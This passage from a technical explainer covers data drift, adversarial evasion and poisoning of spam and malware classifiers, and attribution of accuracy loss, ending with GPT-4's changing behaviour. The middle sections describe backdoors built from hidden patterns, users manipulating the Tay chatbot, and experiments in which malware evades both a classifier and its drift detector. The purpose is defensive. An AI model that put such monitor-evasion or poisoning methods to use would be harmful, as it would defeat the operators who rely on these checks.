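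*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from inside Google, says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to poison Gmail's spam filter. They report huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping that the filter will learn to let it through. Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls them malicious but doesn't explain how Google ruled out an honest change of opinion among users.

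Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is a less clear case. Microsoft designed it to sound like a good-natured young American. Within hours it was posting racially and politically charged messages, at first repeating users' words and later producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, head of Microsoft Research, then apologised for the tweets and called them unintended.

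Tay's replies alone could not confirm Microsoft's explanation that users had coordinated, because unconnected people who each tried to provoke the bot might have drawn out the same messages. To show coordination, Microsoft would need records of who wrote what and when. The company had an interest in this explanation, since the alternative was that it had released an unprepared product. The statement also doesn't establish whether the attack was evasion or poisoning. A bot can repeat a user's words without learning anything, but if it produced offensive messages of its own, it might have learned from what users sent.

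### What each attack changes

The symbols from the first section help to show which monitors can detect which attack. All mail is a mixture of spam and legitimate messages:

P(X) = P(spam) · P(X|spam) + P(legitimate) · P(X|legitimate)

A spammer who disguises messages changes only one term on the right, P(X|spam), though this can also change P(Y|X), as the first section explained. P(X) changes too, but if the amount of spam stays the same, the share of messages with any given trait can change by at most P(spam).

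This limit matters most where attacks are rare. In Solozobov's payment data, 3.5% of payments were fraudulent. Even if every fraudster changed methods at once, no feature's distribution could move by more than 3.5 percentage points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 3,000 payments in each sample for a gap of that size to be significant, and real changes would be smaller. Solozobov describes evasion as leaving P(X) unchanged, which is an idealisation but nearly true when fraud is rare.

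Some methods look for a change in P(Y|X) without labels, by counting the cases near the classifier's decision boundary or measuring how often two classifiers disagree. Solozobov points out that these methods assume the change will show up in the classifiers' behaviour, and that attackers can craft inputs to keep it from showing up.

Poisoning with false labels changes the recorded label, which can be written Y*, just as X* stood for recorded features. The mail and the users' real opinions stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people judge a mass mailing, and 900 of them press "spam". If the senders add 1,800 false "not spam" reports, the recorded share of spam verdicts falls from 90% to 32%. A filter trained on these reports lets the mailing through. If accuracy is measured against the same reports, that decision is scored as correct, so measured accuracy can rise while true accuracy falls.

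Attackers can also poison a model without false labels. They submit harmless examples that carry an inconspicuous pattern, which the model learns to associate with harmlessness. They later add the same pattern to malicious cases. Researchers call this a backdoor.

| Attack | P(X) in live use | P(Y\|X) | Training labels | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes, often slightly | Changes | Correct once they arrive | True labels, or input tests if attacks are common |
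| Poisoning with false labels | Unchanged | Unchanged | False | Labels from a trusted source |
| Poisoning with a hidden pattern | Unchanged until the attackers use the pattern | Unchanged until then | Correct | Close inspection of the training examples |

Bursztein recommends two checks that suit the second row. An operator can run each newly trained classifier beside its predecessor on the same traffic and count the verdicts that differ. The operator can also keep a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must judge correctly before release. Neither check is likely to expose a hidden pattern, because a backdoored model behaves normally on inputs that lack the pattern.

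Oda (2026) points out in *What Changed?* that error-based detectors, such as the Drift Detection Method and ADWIN, attribute every alarm to a change in P(Y|X), even when only P(X) has changed. Domain classifiers can report only changes in P(X). Oda's own monitor named the type of change correctly in all 40 test runs, though its true error rate could still be up to about 9%. But even knowing the type of change for certain wouldn't identify an attack, because P(Y|X) changes both when spammers disguise their messages and when users tire of a newsletter.

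### When the drift defence lets the attack in

Automatic responses to drift give attackers another opening. When the Drift Detection Method raises an alarm, for instance, the system trains a replacement model on recent cases. An attacker who can fake a drift may therefore get the operator to replace a good model with one trained on the attacker's data. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), Korycki and Krawczyk warned that false data can trigger needless adaptation or slow a system's adaptation to a real change. They concluded that existing detectors could not tell real drift from adversarial drift.

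Korycki and Krawczyk's alternative is a detector that is itself trained on the stream. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs. When the data change, the network rebuilds them less accurately, and a rise in this error signals drift. They modified the training so that corrupted examples have less influence on the network. They considered attacks that inject individual false examples or a whole false concept, and they report that the detector was highly robust on both fully and sparsely labelled streams. Robust here means that the detector keeps working when someone injects false data. An alarm still doesn't identify who caused the change, and false data as consistent as a genuine change would presumably be hard to discount.

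Malware classifiers face a similar problem, because both malicious and harmless software change from month to month. Two tools, Transcend (2017) and CADE (2021), check individual files instead of the whole stream and flag those that don't resemble the training data.

- CADE compresses each file to a point, using a network that places files of the same class close together. It measures the file's distance from the centre of each class and compares it with the median distance for that class. A file that fits no class counts as drifted.
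- Transcend calculates what share of a class's training files are at least as unusual for that class as the new file. If the share is 3% for the predicted class and 60% for the other class, the tool multiplies 0.03 by (1 − 0.60) and gets 0.012. A low score means a poor fit.

Analysts can check the flagged files by hand, and operators often add them to the next training set.

### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

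To get past such a system, an attacker must fool the classifier without looking unusual to the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested how hard this is in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They used one collection of Windows files and one of Android apps, and paired a neural-network classifier with either CADE or Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend. They trained the system on older files and tested it on a later month's files, 6,212 for Windows and 4,103 for Android. An analyst could examine only the 500 most drifted files. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled a malicious file harmless and the file stayed out of those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the training files and practised on substitute models. All results are averages over 30 runs.

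The classifier alone gave little protection against evasion. Depending on how much the attacker could change, 78% to 100% of the malicious Windows files and 72% to 99% of the Android apps got past it. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often. With CADE added, however, the success rate against the two together fell once the changes passed a certain size, because the files then looked unlike anything in the training data.

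Transcendent had a different weakness because, in this set-up, it judged how typical a file was by its distance from the classifier's decision boundary. A file pushed far to the harmless side therefore looked typical, so some of the large changes that let CADE detect files worked better against Transcendent. Transcendent was easiest to attack when it relied on the malware classifier's own internal representation of the files.

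To poison the training data, the attacker added correctly labelled harmless files containing a hidden pattern. Adding 100 such files to a training set of more than 22,000 was enough for all malware carrying the pattern to get past the Windows classifier when it was used without the drift detector. When the two were used together, adding more poisoned files could make the attack succeed less often. The network behind CADE had to separate the poisoned files, and because there was too little room near the centre of the harmless class, it moved them outwards. In one configuration with a small network, the average anomaly score of the attacker's files rose from 504 to 1,016 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network on the same Windows data, the scores fell slightly, so operators can't rely on this effect.

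The design of the experiment also shows how natural drift can hide an attack. The attacker's file only has to look less unusual than the 500th most unusual file of that month, which is easier when ordinary software is changing quickly. Human review doesn't stop the poisoning, even though Yang and colleagues assumed that analysts label every file correctly, because the poisoned files really are harmless. The drift detector even helps select them for retraining, because the operator retrains on the files that look most drifted. The test favours the attacker in one respect, since every file added at retraining was poisoned.

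### Alarms with and without poisoning

In a second experiment, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five classifiers that learn continuously from a stream of network traffic from connected household devices. They poisoned varying shares of the training cases, from none to all, either by replacing labels with wrong ones or by adding random noise to the features. They then recorded drift alarms from the Early Drift Detection Method, which tracks the spacing between a classifier's errors.

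| Classifier | Accuracy with 0%, 40% and 100% of labels altered | Drift alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94%, 94%, 6% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94%, 94%, 6% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94%, 84%, 6% | 13, 3, 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 90%, 19%, 6% | 0, 15, 10 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 94%, 29%, 6% | 2, 5, 7 |

The number of alarms is a poor guide to poisoning. When Nwokoye and colleagues altered every label, two classifiers produced more alarms than they had without poisoning, and the other three produced fewer than the 13 each had produced without it. The researchers also checked whether alarms coincided with altered cases. None did when they changed labels, and at most one per run did when they added noise, in one case 1 out of 24. They conclude that a drift alarm is not conclusive proof of poisoning.

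The mismatch between the alarms and the altered training cases is weaker evidence than it seems. When the researchers altered every training label, any alarm on a training case would have coincided with an altered one, yet none did. The alarms probably arose on separate test cases, and if so, a match in position means little. The researchers also used a single dataset and didn't repeat the runs.

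In each run with 13 alarms, the classifier's accuracy and precision were exactly what it would score by always giving the more common answer. The Hoeffding Tree did this both with clean labels and with 40% of them altered, so it made the same errors in the same order and the detector raised the same 13 alarms. No detector could have distinguished the poisoned run from the clean one using the sequence of errors alone.

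There is less evidence on how drift alarms respond to evasion. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) reports that evasion cut one undefended model's accuracy from 99.6% to 83.4%, but it counts drift alarms only on unaltered inputs.

### Why data alone can't prove intent

The two Hoeffding Tree runs illustrate a general argument. Let D be everything a monitor records, such as inputs, predictions and labels. Suppose an attacker can produce the same records, with the same probabilities, as some innocent change:

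P(D | attack) = P(D | innocent change)

If D is equally likely under an attack and an innocent change, any test based on D will give each verdict equally often in both cases. A test that wrongly labels 5% of innocent changes as attacks will also catch only 5% of attacks, which is no better than labelling changes at random. A larger sample or a better algorithm doesn't help as long as the two probabilities are equal. In the mass-mailing example, 1,800 false "not spam" reports produce the same totals as 1,800 sincere ones.

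This limit differs from the one in Solozobov's experiment, where monitors missed a harmful change because they had no labels. Correct labels would have revealed that change but not whether anyone intended it, because P(Y|X) can change in the same way with or without an attacker.

The argument is valid, but it assumes an attacker who can imitate an innocent change in everything the operator records, and real attackers work under constraints. In the Windows collection, they could alter only 17 of 2,381 features without breaking the file, and the changes that best fooled the classifier could make the file easier for CADE to detect. The adversary-aware spam filter succeeded because Dalvi and colleagues knew which changes the spammer could practically make. That knowledge came from outside the messages and made some explanations of a message more likely than others.

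Bursztein advises operators to limit how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data. If a mail provider counted at most three reports per account, the 1,800 false reports would need at least 600 accounts. Attackers respond by creating fake accounts, buying them or taking over other people's computers, and Bursztein says these limits are a major reason for the black market in accounts. All this costs money, and accounts bought in bulk may share creation dates, addresses or habits that sincere users don't.

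Timing can also help identify an attack. In Bursztein's experience, new attacks tend to follow a product launch or a rise in how much attackers can earn. Launches are an ambiguous clue, though, because they also bring new legitimate users. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to mine it on its cloud machines without paying. Google's anomaly detection picked this up because mining drastically changes a machine's use of resources. A paying customer who mined bitcoin would have produced much the same usage curve, so the curve alone couldn't establish abuse. The signs of abuse were stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts.

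Such patterns can have innocent explanations. A newsletter that asks its readers to press "not spam" would cause a sudden burst of sincere reports that all favour one sender. Attackers can also imitate honest users more closely by ageing their accounts or spreading their reports over months. If they match every record the operator keeps, the same argument applies to the larger set of records, but each additional record makes the imitation slower and more expensive.

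Clear signs of manipulation may not reveal who was responsible. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalised. Hundreds of fake likes on a photo show that someone tampered with the count, but the photo's owner may have had nothing to do with it.

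## Attributing a performance drop to its causes, 2021 to 2026

A fall in accuracy often has more than one cause. A spam filter may lose 20 points of accuracy because newsletters now make up more of the mail and because users have become less tolerant of them. To decide what to fix first, the operator needs to know roughly how much each change contributed. Since 2021, researchers have published several methods for estimating this. An operator can use them after an alarm, given data from before and after the change and, for most of the methods, the correct labels.

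### Replacing one mechanism at a time

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, asked which parts of a process account for a change in the data it produces. They worked at Amazon, and one of their examples is a retailer whose average stock has fallen. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable then has a causal mechanism, which is the distribution of its values given its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the distribution of all the data:

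P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

The method estimates every mechanism twice, once from the old data and once from the new. It then replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the quantity of interest, such as average stock. The effect of a replacement can depend on which mechanisms have already been replaced, so Budhathoki and colleagues average it over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, applied here to mechanisms instead of features.

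Two samples from an unchanged process never match exactly, and the method would assign these chance differences to some mechanism. To prevent this, the researchers first test whether a variable still differs between the two samples when its direct causes have the same values. If they find no difference, they give that variable's mechanism a share of zero.

They tried the method on United States census records from 1994, comparing men with women instead of one period with another. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Across 30,718 people, the mechanism for occupation accounted for nearly all of the difference in income, meaning that men and women with the same education held different jobs. The shares of the other two mechanisms were close to zero. The researchers suggest choice of subject and family care as possible reasons, but neither was in their graph,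 so the analysis could not distinguish between them.

### From changed data to lost accuracy

A small change in the data may reduce a model's performance far more than a large one, which may have no effect. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, therefore break down the change in performance rather than the change in the data.

Suppose newsletters used to make up 10% of the mail the spam filter checks. The filter judged 72% of newsletters and 92% of other messages correctly, so its accuracy was 0.10 × 0.72 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.90. Newsletters now make up 30% of the mail, and users have begun to report many of them as spam, along with some other mail they used to accept. The filter now judges only 35% of newsletters and 85% of other messages correctly, so its accuracy is 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.70.

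1. Draw the causal graph. If users read a message and then judge it, the arrow runs from X to Y, and the mechanisms are P(X) and P(Y|X).
2. List every set of mechanisms that could have changed. Here there are four: neither, P(X) alone, P(Y|X) alone, and both. Ten mechanisms would give 1,024 sets, so with many mechanisms the method relies on approximations.
3. Estimate the value of each set, which is the change in performance if only the mechanisms in that set had changed.
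4. Average each mechanism's effect over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change.

The third step is the hard one, because nobody has ever received mail in which the mix of messages was new and the users' opinions were old. Zhang and colleagues simulate such mail by importance weighting: they count some of the old messages more heavily than others. If only P(X) changes, the weight of a message is

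w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

A newsletter gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and any other message gets 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. The weighted accuracy is 0.10 × 3 × 0.72 + 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.92, which is about 0.86.

Real messages have too many features to count how often each combination occurs, so the researchers train a classifier to distinguish new messages from old ones and convert its probabilities into weights. With equal numbers of old and new messages, a newsletter has a 75% chance of being new, and 0.75 / 0.25 again gives a weight of 3. For P(Y|X), they train two such classifiers, one that uses only the message and another that also uses the users' verdict. Dividing the second classifier's odds by the first's gives the weight.

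| Mechanisms that changed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0 |
| P(X) only | 0.86 | 4 |
| P(Y\|X) only | 0.80 | 10 |
| Both | 0.70 | 20 |

With two mechanisms there are only two possible orders, so each Shapley share is the average of two losses:

Share of P(X) = ½ × [(0.90 − 0.86) + (0.80 − 0.70)] = 0.07

Share of P(Y|X) = ½ × [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.86 − 0.70)] = 0.13

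The change in the mail therefore accounts for 7 points of the 20-point loss, and the change in users' verdicts accounts for the other 13.

### Splitting the interaction

Separately, the two changes would have caused losses of 4 and 10 points, or 14 in total. The other 6 points are an interaction, a loss that occurs only because both changed. The filter's error rate rose by 37 points for newsletters and by 7 points for other mail, and newsletters' share of the mail grew by 20 percentage points, so the interaction is 0.20 × (37 − 7) = 6 points. The Shapley value assigns 3 of these points to each mechanism.

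That equal split is a convention. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as equal shares for players who contribute equally, but nothing in the mail data requires an operator to adopt those conditions. If the operator assumes that the newsletters changed first, they get a share of 4 and the users get 16. If the operator assumes that the users changed first, each gets 10. The operator could also assign 4 to the newsletters and 10 to the users, and report the remaining 6 as unassigned.

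In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues at Amazon (2026) argue that when causes can occur in only one order, the Shapley value averages over orders that could not have happened. The group includes two of the researchers behind the 2021 method. For example, if the flood of newsletters made users lose patience, only the split of 4 and 16 describes a possible sequence. However, one could then also blame the flood for all 20 points, because users would not have changed their minds without it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that mechanisms change independently.

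On real data, the choice of method can change which causes appear to matter most. Zhou and colleagues compared the causal method with a simpler one that breaks revenue into its arithmetic components in a fixed order. They applied both to year-to-year changes in revenue for two vendors on an online shopping site. For the first vendor, the contributions of page views and the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase) swapped places between the two methods. Nobody knew the true contributions, so the comparison couldn't show which method was right. The methods also differed in whether one cause could affect another, so the fixed order isn't the only possible explanation for the swap.

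An operator can check how much the convention matters by comparing the most extreme orders. In the spam example, users' verdicts account for at least half of the loss in either order, so collecting fresh verdicts makes sense whichever split the operator prefers.

### Two medical cases

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die. They trained the model on records from four hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to four in the South, using only 250 southern patients. They also removed many older patients from the training data so that they knew one cause of the decline in advance. They measured performance by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower score is better.

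The score worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. When the researchers added older patients to the training data and retrained, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%, more than when they retrained on the southern patients alone or on both regions' data combined. The reduction exceeded the 29.5% attributed to age because an attribution describes one fixed model, and retraining produces a different one. The method identified the cause that the researchers had planted, but they had no known answer to check the other 70% of the decline against.

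Their second case used microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. They trained a tumour classifier for each hospital and tested it on images from the other four. Most of the lost accuracy came from changes in P(X), the appearance of the images, and little from changes in P(Y|X), the way pathologists label them. This agrees with earlier findings that a classifier does better on this dataset if it adapts to unlabelled images from the new hospital.

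### When the graph is wrong

Both methods depend on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a linear model's loss rises by the same amount whether X causes Y and X has shifted, or Y causes X and Y has shifted. The correct attribution is different in each case, and data alone generally can't establish which variable causes the other.

An arrow drawn the wrong way can lead the operator to a cause that doesn't exist. In the label shift from the first section, spam rises from 32% to 90% of the mail, while the filter still catches two-thirds of spam and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate mail. Accuracy falls from about 89% to 70%. The correct arrow runs from Y to X, because a sender decides to send spam and then writes the message. With that arrow, the calculation attributes the whole 19-point loss to P(Y). If the operator instead draws the arrow from X to Y, and describes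 each message only by whether it has the traits that the filter stops, the same calculation attributes a 16-point gain to P(X) and a 35-point loss to P(Y|X). The operator would conclude that users had changed their minds about what spam is, when only its share of the mail had changed.

For spam, people could defend drawing the arrow in either direction, because senders decide what to write and readers decide what to report. Mistakes are easier to make in larger systems because there are many more possible graphs. Zhou and colleagues point out that m variables allow up to 2^(m(m−1)) arrangements of arrows, or about a million for five variables. They also found the Shapley method unreliable with about 30 observations even when the graph was right, so a firm that compares one month's daily figures with the next month's may not have enough data.

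### A decomposition that needs no graph

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, ask a narrower question that requires no causal graph: how much of the loss comes from a change in P(X), and how much from a change in P(Y|X)? An operator can compare old and new verdicts only on kinds of messages that occur in both periods. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to messages that are common in both:

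S(x) is proportional to P_old(x) · P_new(x) / (P_old(x) + P_new(x))

In the spam example this gives newsletters 16% of the weight and other mail 84%. Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the filter's error rates on messages of kind x before and after the change. The rise in the overall error rate then has three parts:

- The average of R_old over S, minus its average over the old mail. This part is large if the new mail contains more of the familiar messages that the filter already found hard.
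- The average of R_new − R_old over S. This measures the effect of P(Y|X).
- The average of R_new over the new mail, minus its average over S. This part is large if the filter does badly on messages that were rare or absent before.

In the example, the three parts are 1.2, 11.8 and 7.0 points. The first and third are due to P(X) and total 8.2 points, and the second is due to P(Y|X). The Shapley shares are 7 for P(X) and 13 for P(Y|X). Cai and colleagues list other ways to define S, one of which lowers the figure for P(Y|X) to about 10.8. They call part of the division between the two P(X) terms arbitrary, but report that their broad conclusions didn't depend much on how they defined S.

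The separate P(X) terms can help an operator choose a remedy. For example, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a person has a job, using only people aged 25 or under. When they applied it to the general population, the decomposition attributed the drop in performance mainly to unfamiliar cases. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. They trained another version on data that included older people but too many young ones, and the first term grew. This time they raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data, by giving more weight to the older people already in the training set.

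In a further test, a model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there but only 61% of the time in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and Maryland residents tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An apparent change in P(Y|X) can therefore mean that the operator did not record a relevant variable, even if people who share all the relevant characteristics behave as they did before.

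Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent kind, although existing benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift. Missing variables may be one reason these changes are so common in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains that tables often omit factors that affect the outcome, whereas in computer vision people label the same picture in much the same way everywhere. Five datasets can't establish how often each shift occurs in deployed systems, but banks and insurers that monitor only their models' inputs while they wait for labels could miss changes in P(Y|X).

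| Assumption | Where it applies | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The causal graph is correct | Causal attribution | The method may blame a mechanism that did not change |
| Mechanisms change independently | Causal attribution | Separate shares lose their meaning if one change caused another |
| Old and new data overlap | Causal attribution of performance, and the three-part decomposition | The weights become undefined for new kinds of case, or the comparison of P(Y\|X) covers only a small part of the data |
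| Correct labels exist for both periods | Causal attribution of performance, and the three-part decomposition | Nobody can measure the effect of P(Y\|X) |

### From a mechanism to an event

Even if all these assumptions hold and the operator learns that a change in P(Y|X) accounts for 13 of the 20 lost points, either tired users or disguised spam could have caused that change. Budhathoki and colleagues expressly exclude adversarial changes from their method, because an attacker can alter the data in arbitrary ways instead of replacing one independent mechanism with another.

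A software fault can also look like a change in P(Y|X). Suppose 95% of messages from senders with a reputation score of zero used to be spam. If the reputation feed fails and the software records a zero for every sender, the spam rate among zero-score messages falls to the rate for all mail, perhaps 32%. An attribution based on the recorded features would show a change in the relation between features and verdicts, even though every user judges mail as before.

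To find the fault, engineers need data lineage, a record of the sources and processing steps behind each feature. Combined with logs of each pipeline run, lineage lets them trace a strange value back to the table or transformation that produced it. Leest and colleagues point out that lineage doesn't show how much the fault harms the model. Most lineage tools also don't cover the whole system. They focus on data pipelines and record links between tables or columns, so an engineer may see that a feature depends on a reputation table but not which row affected a particular message.

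*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, published in October 2025, proposes combining lineage with causal attribution. Its ML System Maps are causal graphs of both the software and the outside world. They contain modulators, which are variables that affect how a processing step works, such as the model version, the age of the data or the rate of parsing errors. In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers will leave and ranks promotions to offer them. If the rankings suddenly change, the investigation has up to three stages.

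1. A map of the whole system shows whether the change began in the data pipeline, in the software that serves the models or in the application that uses their predictions. The alert goes to the team responsible.
2. That team opens a detailed map of its own part. If the attribution points to a modulator, such as parsing errors, the team has found the cause. If it points to an intermediate result, engineers must investigate by hand.
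3. If the data had already changed when they entered the pipeline, a map of the outside world may explain why. Customers may be less active because the quality of the service has fallen, for instance. If no known outside factor explains the change, the outcome is "cannot determine".

The last outcome is a useful safeguard, because a team that finds no internal fault may otherwise assume that the world changed. Leest and colleagues proposed the maps but had not yet tested them on a simulated or real system. The method also requires records linking each decision to the data behind it, which few firms keep. Even a complete map would not show whether someone broke the parser by mistake or on purpose.

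### Testing population changes and data faults together

The same researchers' *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) addresses a narrower problem. Before new labels arrive, it separates changes in the population from faults in how the pipeline produces features. The first section described what happens when an estimate is based on the wrong one. To prevent this, the paper recreates both changes on old data with known labels.

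If logs show that customers' ages are missing from 60% of current records, the method deletes the age from a random 60% of the old records and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does. It then reweights the old records to match the current population on features that the fault didn't affect, such as country. Finally, it runs the model on these records and scores the predictions against the known labels to estimate how well the model performs today.

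To find out which fault is worth fixing, the method runs the test again without one of the faults. If V is the model's performance, the gain from repairing fault j is

V(current population, all current faults except j) − V(current population, all current faults)

Leest and colleagues tested six kinds of fault: missing fields, failed joins between tables, out-of-date snapshots, delayed event streams, changes in how source data is converted to features, and partly completed software updates. They added these faults to twelve benchmark tasks and to three datasets covering longer periods, on subscribers leaving a music service, trip durations and loan defaults. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, when estimating current accuracy with missing data.

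| Method | Twelve benchmark tasks | Music subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Recreate the population change only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Recreate the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Recreate both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Recreating both changes also gave the smallest errors in most other comparisons. One exception was loan defaults, where assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score when data were missing. Including the population change reduced the average error in the estimates of repair gains for every combination of dataset, fault type and performance measure.

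The method measures the effect of a fault that someone has already found. In the experiments, the researchers specified which faults they had inserted, which gave the method an important advantage. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, they left some unspecified, and the errors grew as they left out more. They did not test what happens if an engineer identifies the wrong fault.

A simulated twelve-week deployment of the subscriber model shows the method's value and its limits. In week 6, the join that supplies customer profiles failed for a substantial share of records, which would probably have triggered the most prominent alert. But repairing the join would have improved performance only a little, while correcting a faulty conversion of payment types would have improved it the most. In week 12, restoring up-to-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also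 missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the proportion of customers who left nearly doubled from the week before. That fall was already in the original data, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

### Replaying and rolling back

All the methods described so far estimate what would have happened if only some things had changed. Operators can often test this directly for the parts of a system they control, by changing one component and keeping the rest fixed.

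The safest way is a replay, in which the operator runs stored inputs through two versions of the system. Suppose that a spam filter's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% over a period that included a model update. The operator runs both versions on mail from before and after the update:

| | Old mail | New mail |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 90% | 73% |
| New filter | 88% | 70% |

The update lowers performance by 2 or 3 points, depending on the mail, and the change in the mail and its labels lowers it by 17 or 18. This table has the same structure as the one behind the Shapley shares, but the operator has measured all four figures and so needs neither importance weights nor a causal graph. The two changes still interact, in this case by one point.

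Replaying old messages through both versions of a filter also reduces the labelling needed, because only messages on which the versions disagree can affect the difference in accuracy. If the two versions classify 400 of 10,000 messages differently, people need to label only those 400. If the old version was right on 300 of them and the new one on 100, the new version got 200 fewer of the 10,000 right, so the update lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

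A replay is only as reliable as the stored inputs. If the operator saved the features but not the original messages, the saved data already contain any errors from a broken feed, and both filters receive the same wrong values. The operator must also restore anything else that could affect the result, such as thresholds, system prompts and retrieved documents. Language models often generate text partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nothing has changed. The operator therefore needs to repeat each run to see how much the results normally vary. A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to different decisions.

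A rollback, which restores an earlier version in live use, includes those reactions. But a recovery after a rollback doesn't prove that the rollback caused it. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, a correct file sometimes replaced the faulty one within minutes, so an engineer who had undone an unrelated change just beforehand might have thought the rollback had fixed the problem. A better test sends a random half of the traffic to the old version and the other half to the new one over the same period, so that both face the same outside conditions. With 1,000 correctly labelled messages in each half and an error rate of about 10%, a difference of more than 2.6 percentage points would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

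Changing one component at a time shows which of them matters, but it can miss overlapping causes. If a new rule and a lower threshold each block the same newsletters, undoing only one makes no difference. The operator has to undo both to see an improvement, then restore each separately. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten components with two versions each have 1,024 combinations. If only one of 64 successive changes caused the drop, the operator can find it in six tests by testing the version halfway through, discarding the half that can't contain the fault and repeating.

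A successful rollback can also mislead an operator about whether there was an attack. If accuracy recovers when the old filter returns, the update may have been faulty, or spammers may have adapted their messages to the new filter and not yet readjusted to the old one. Running mail from before the update through both filters helps to separate these explanations, because spammers couldn't have tailored that mail to a filter that didn't yet exist. If the new filter does clearly worse, the update caused at least part of the drop. If both do equally well, spammers may have adapted, but the mail may also have changed for harmless reasons in a way that the old filter handles better.

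An update can make a spam filter less accurate because somebody poisoned its training data. To test this, the operator can remove the suspect "not spam" reports, retrain the filter with everything else unchanged and replay the same mail. If accuracy returns, those reports caused the drop, though the people who sent them may have done so in good faith.

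## Detecting changes in a model behind an API, 2023 to 2026

An operator needs both versions of a model to compare them on old inputs, and it must be able to restore the old version to roll back. Many firms that use language models can do neither because they rent a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the provider's computers and receive an answer. The provider can change the model, its settings or its servers at any time, and the customer may notice only that the answers are different.

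### The dispute over GPT-4

By mid-2023 many users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered at the same time. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits also fell, from 52% to 10%.

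The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the popular reading of these results in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was testing the numbers. The June version had also added text around the code in its programs, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability.

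Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2023. They added 500 composite numbers and a puzzle about counting "happy" numbers, which reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. They also checked the code after removing the extra text.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Both together | 84.0% | 51.1% |
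| Programs, exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs, with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Happy numbers, when asked to work step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, when asked only for the answer | 27.0% | 32.0% |

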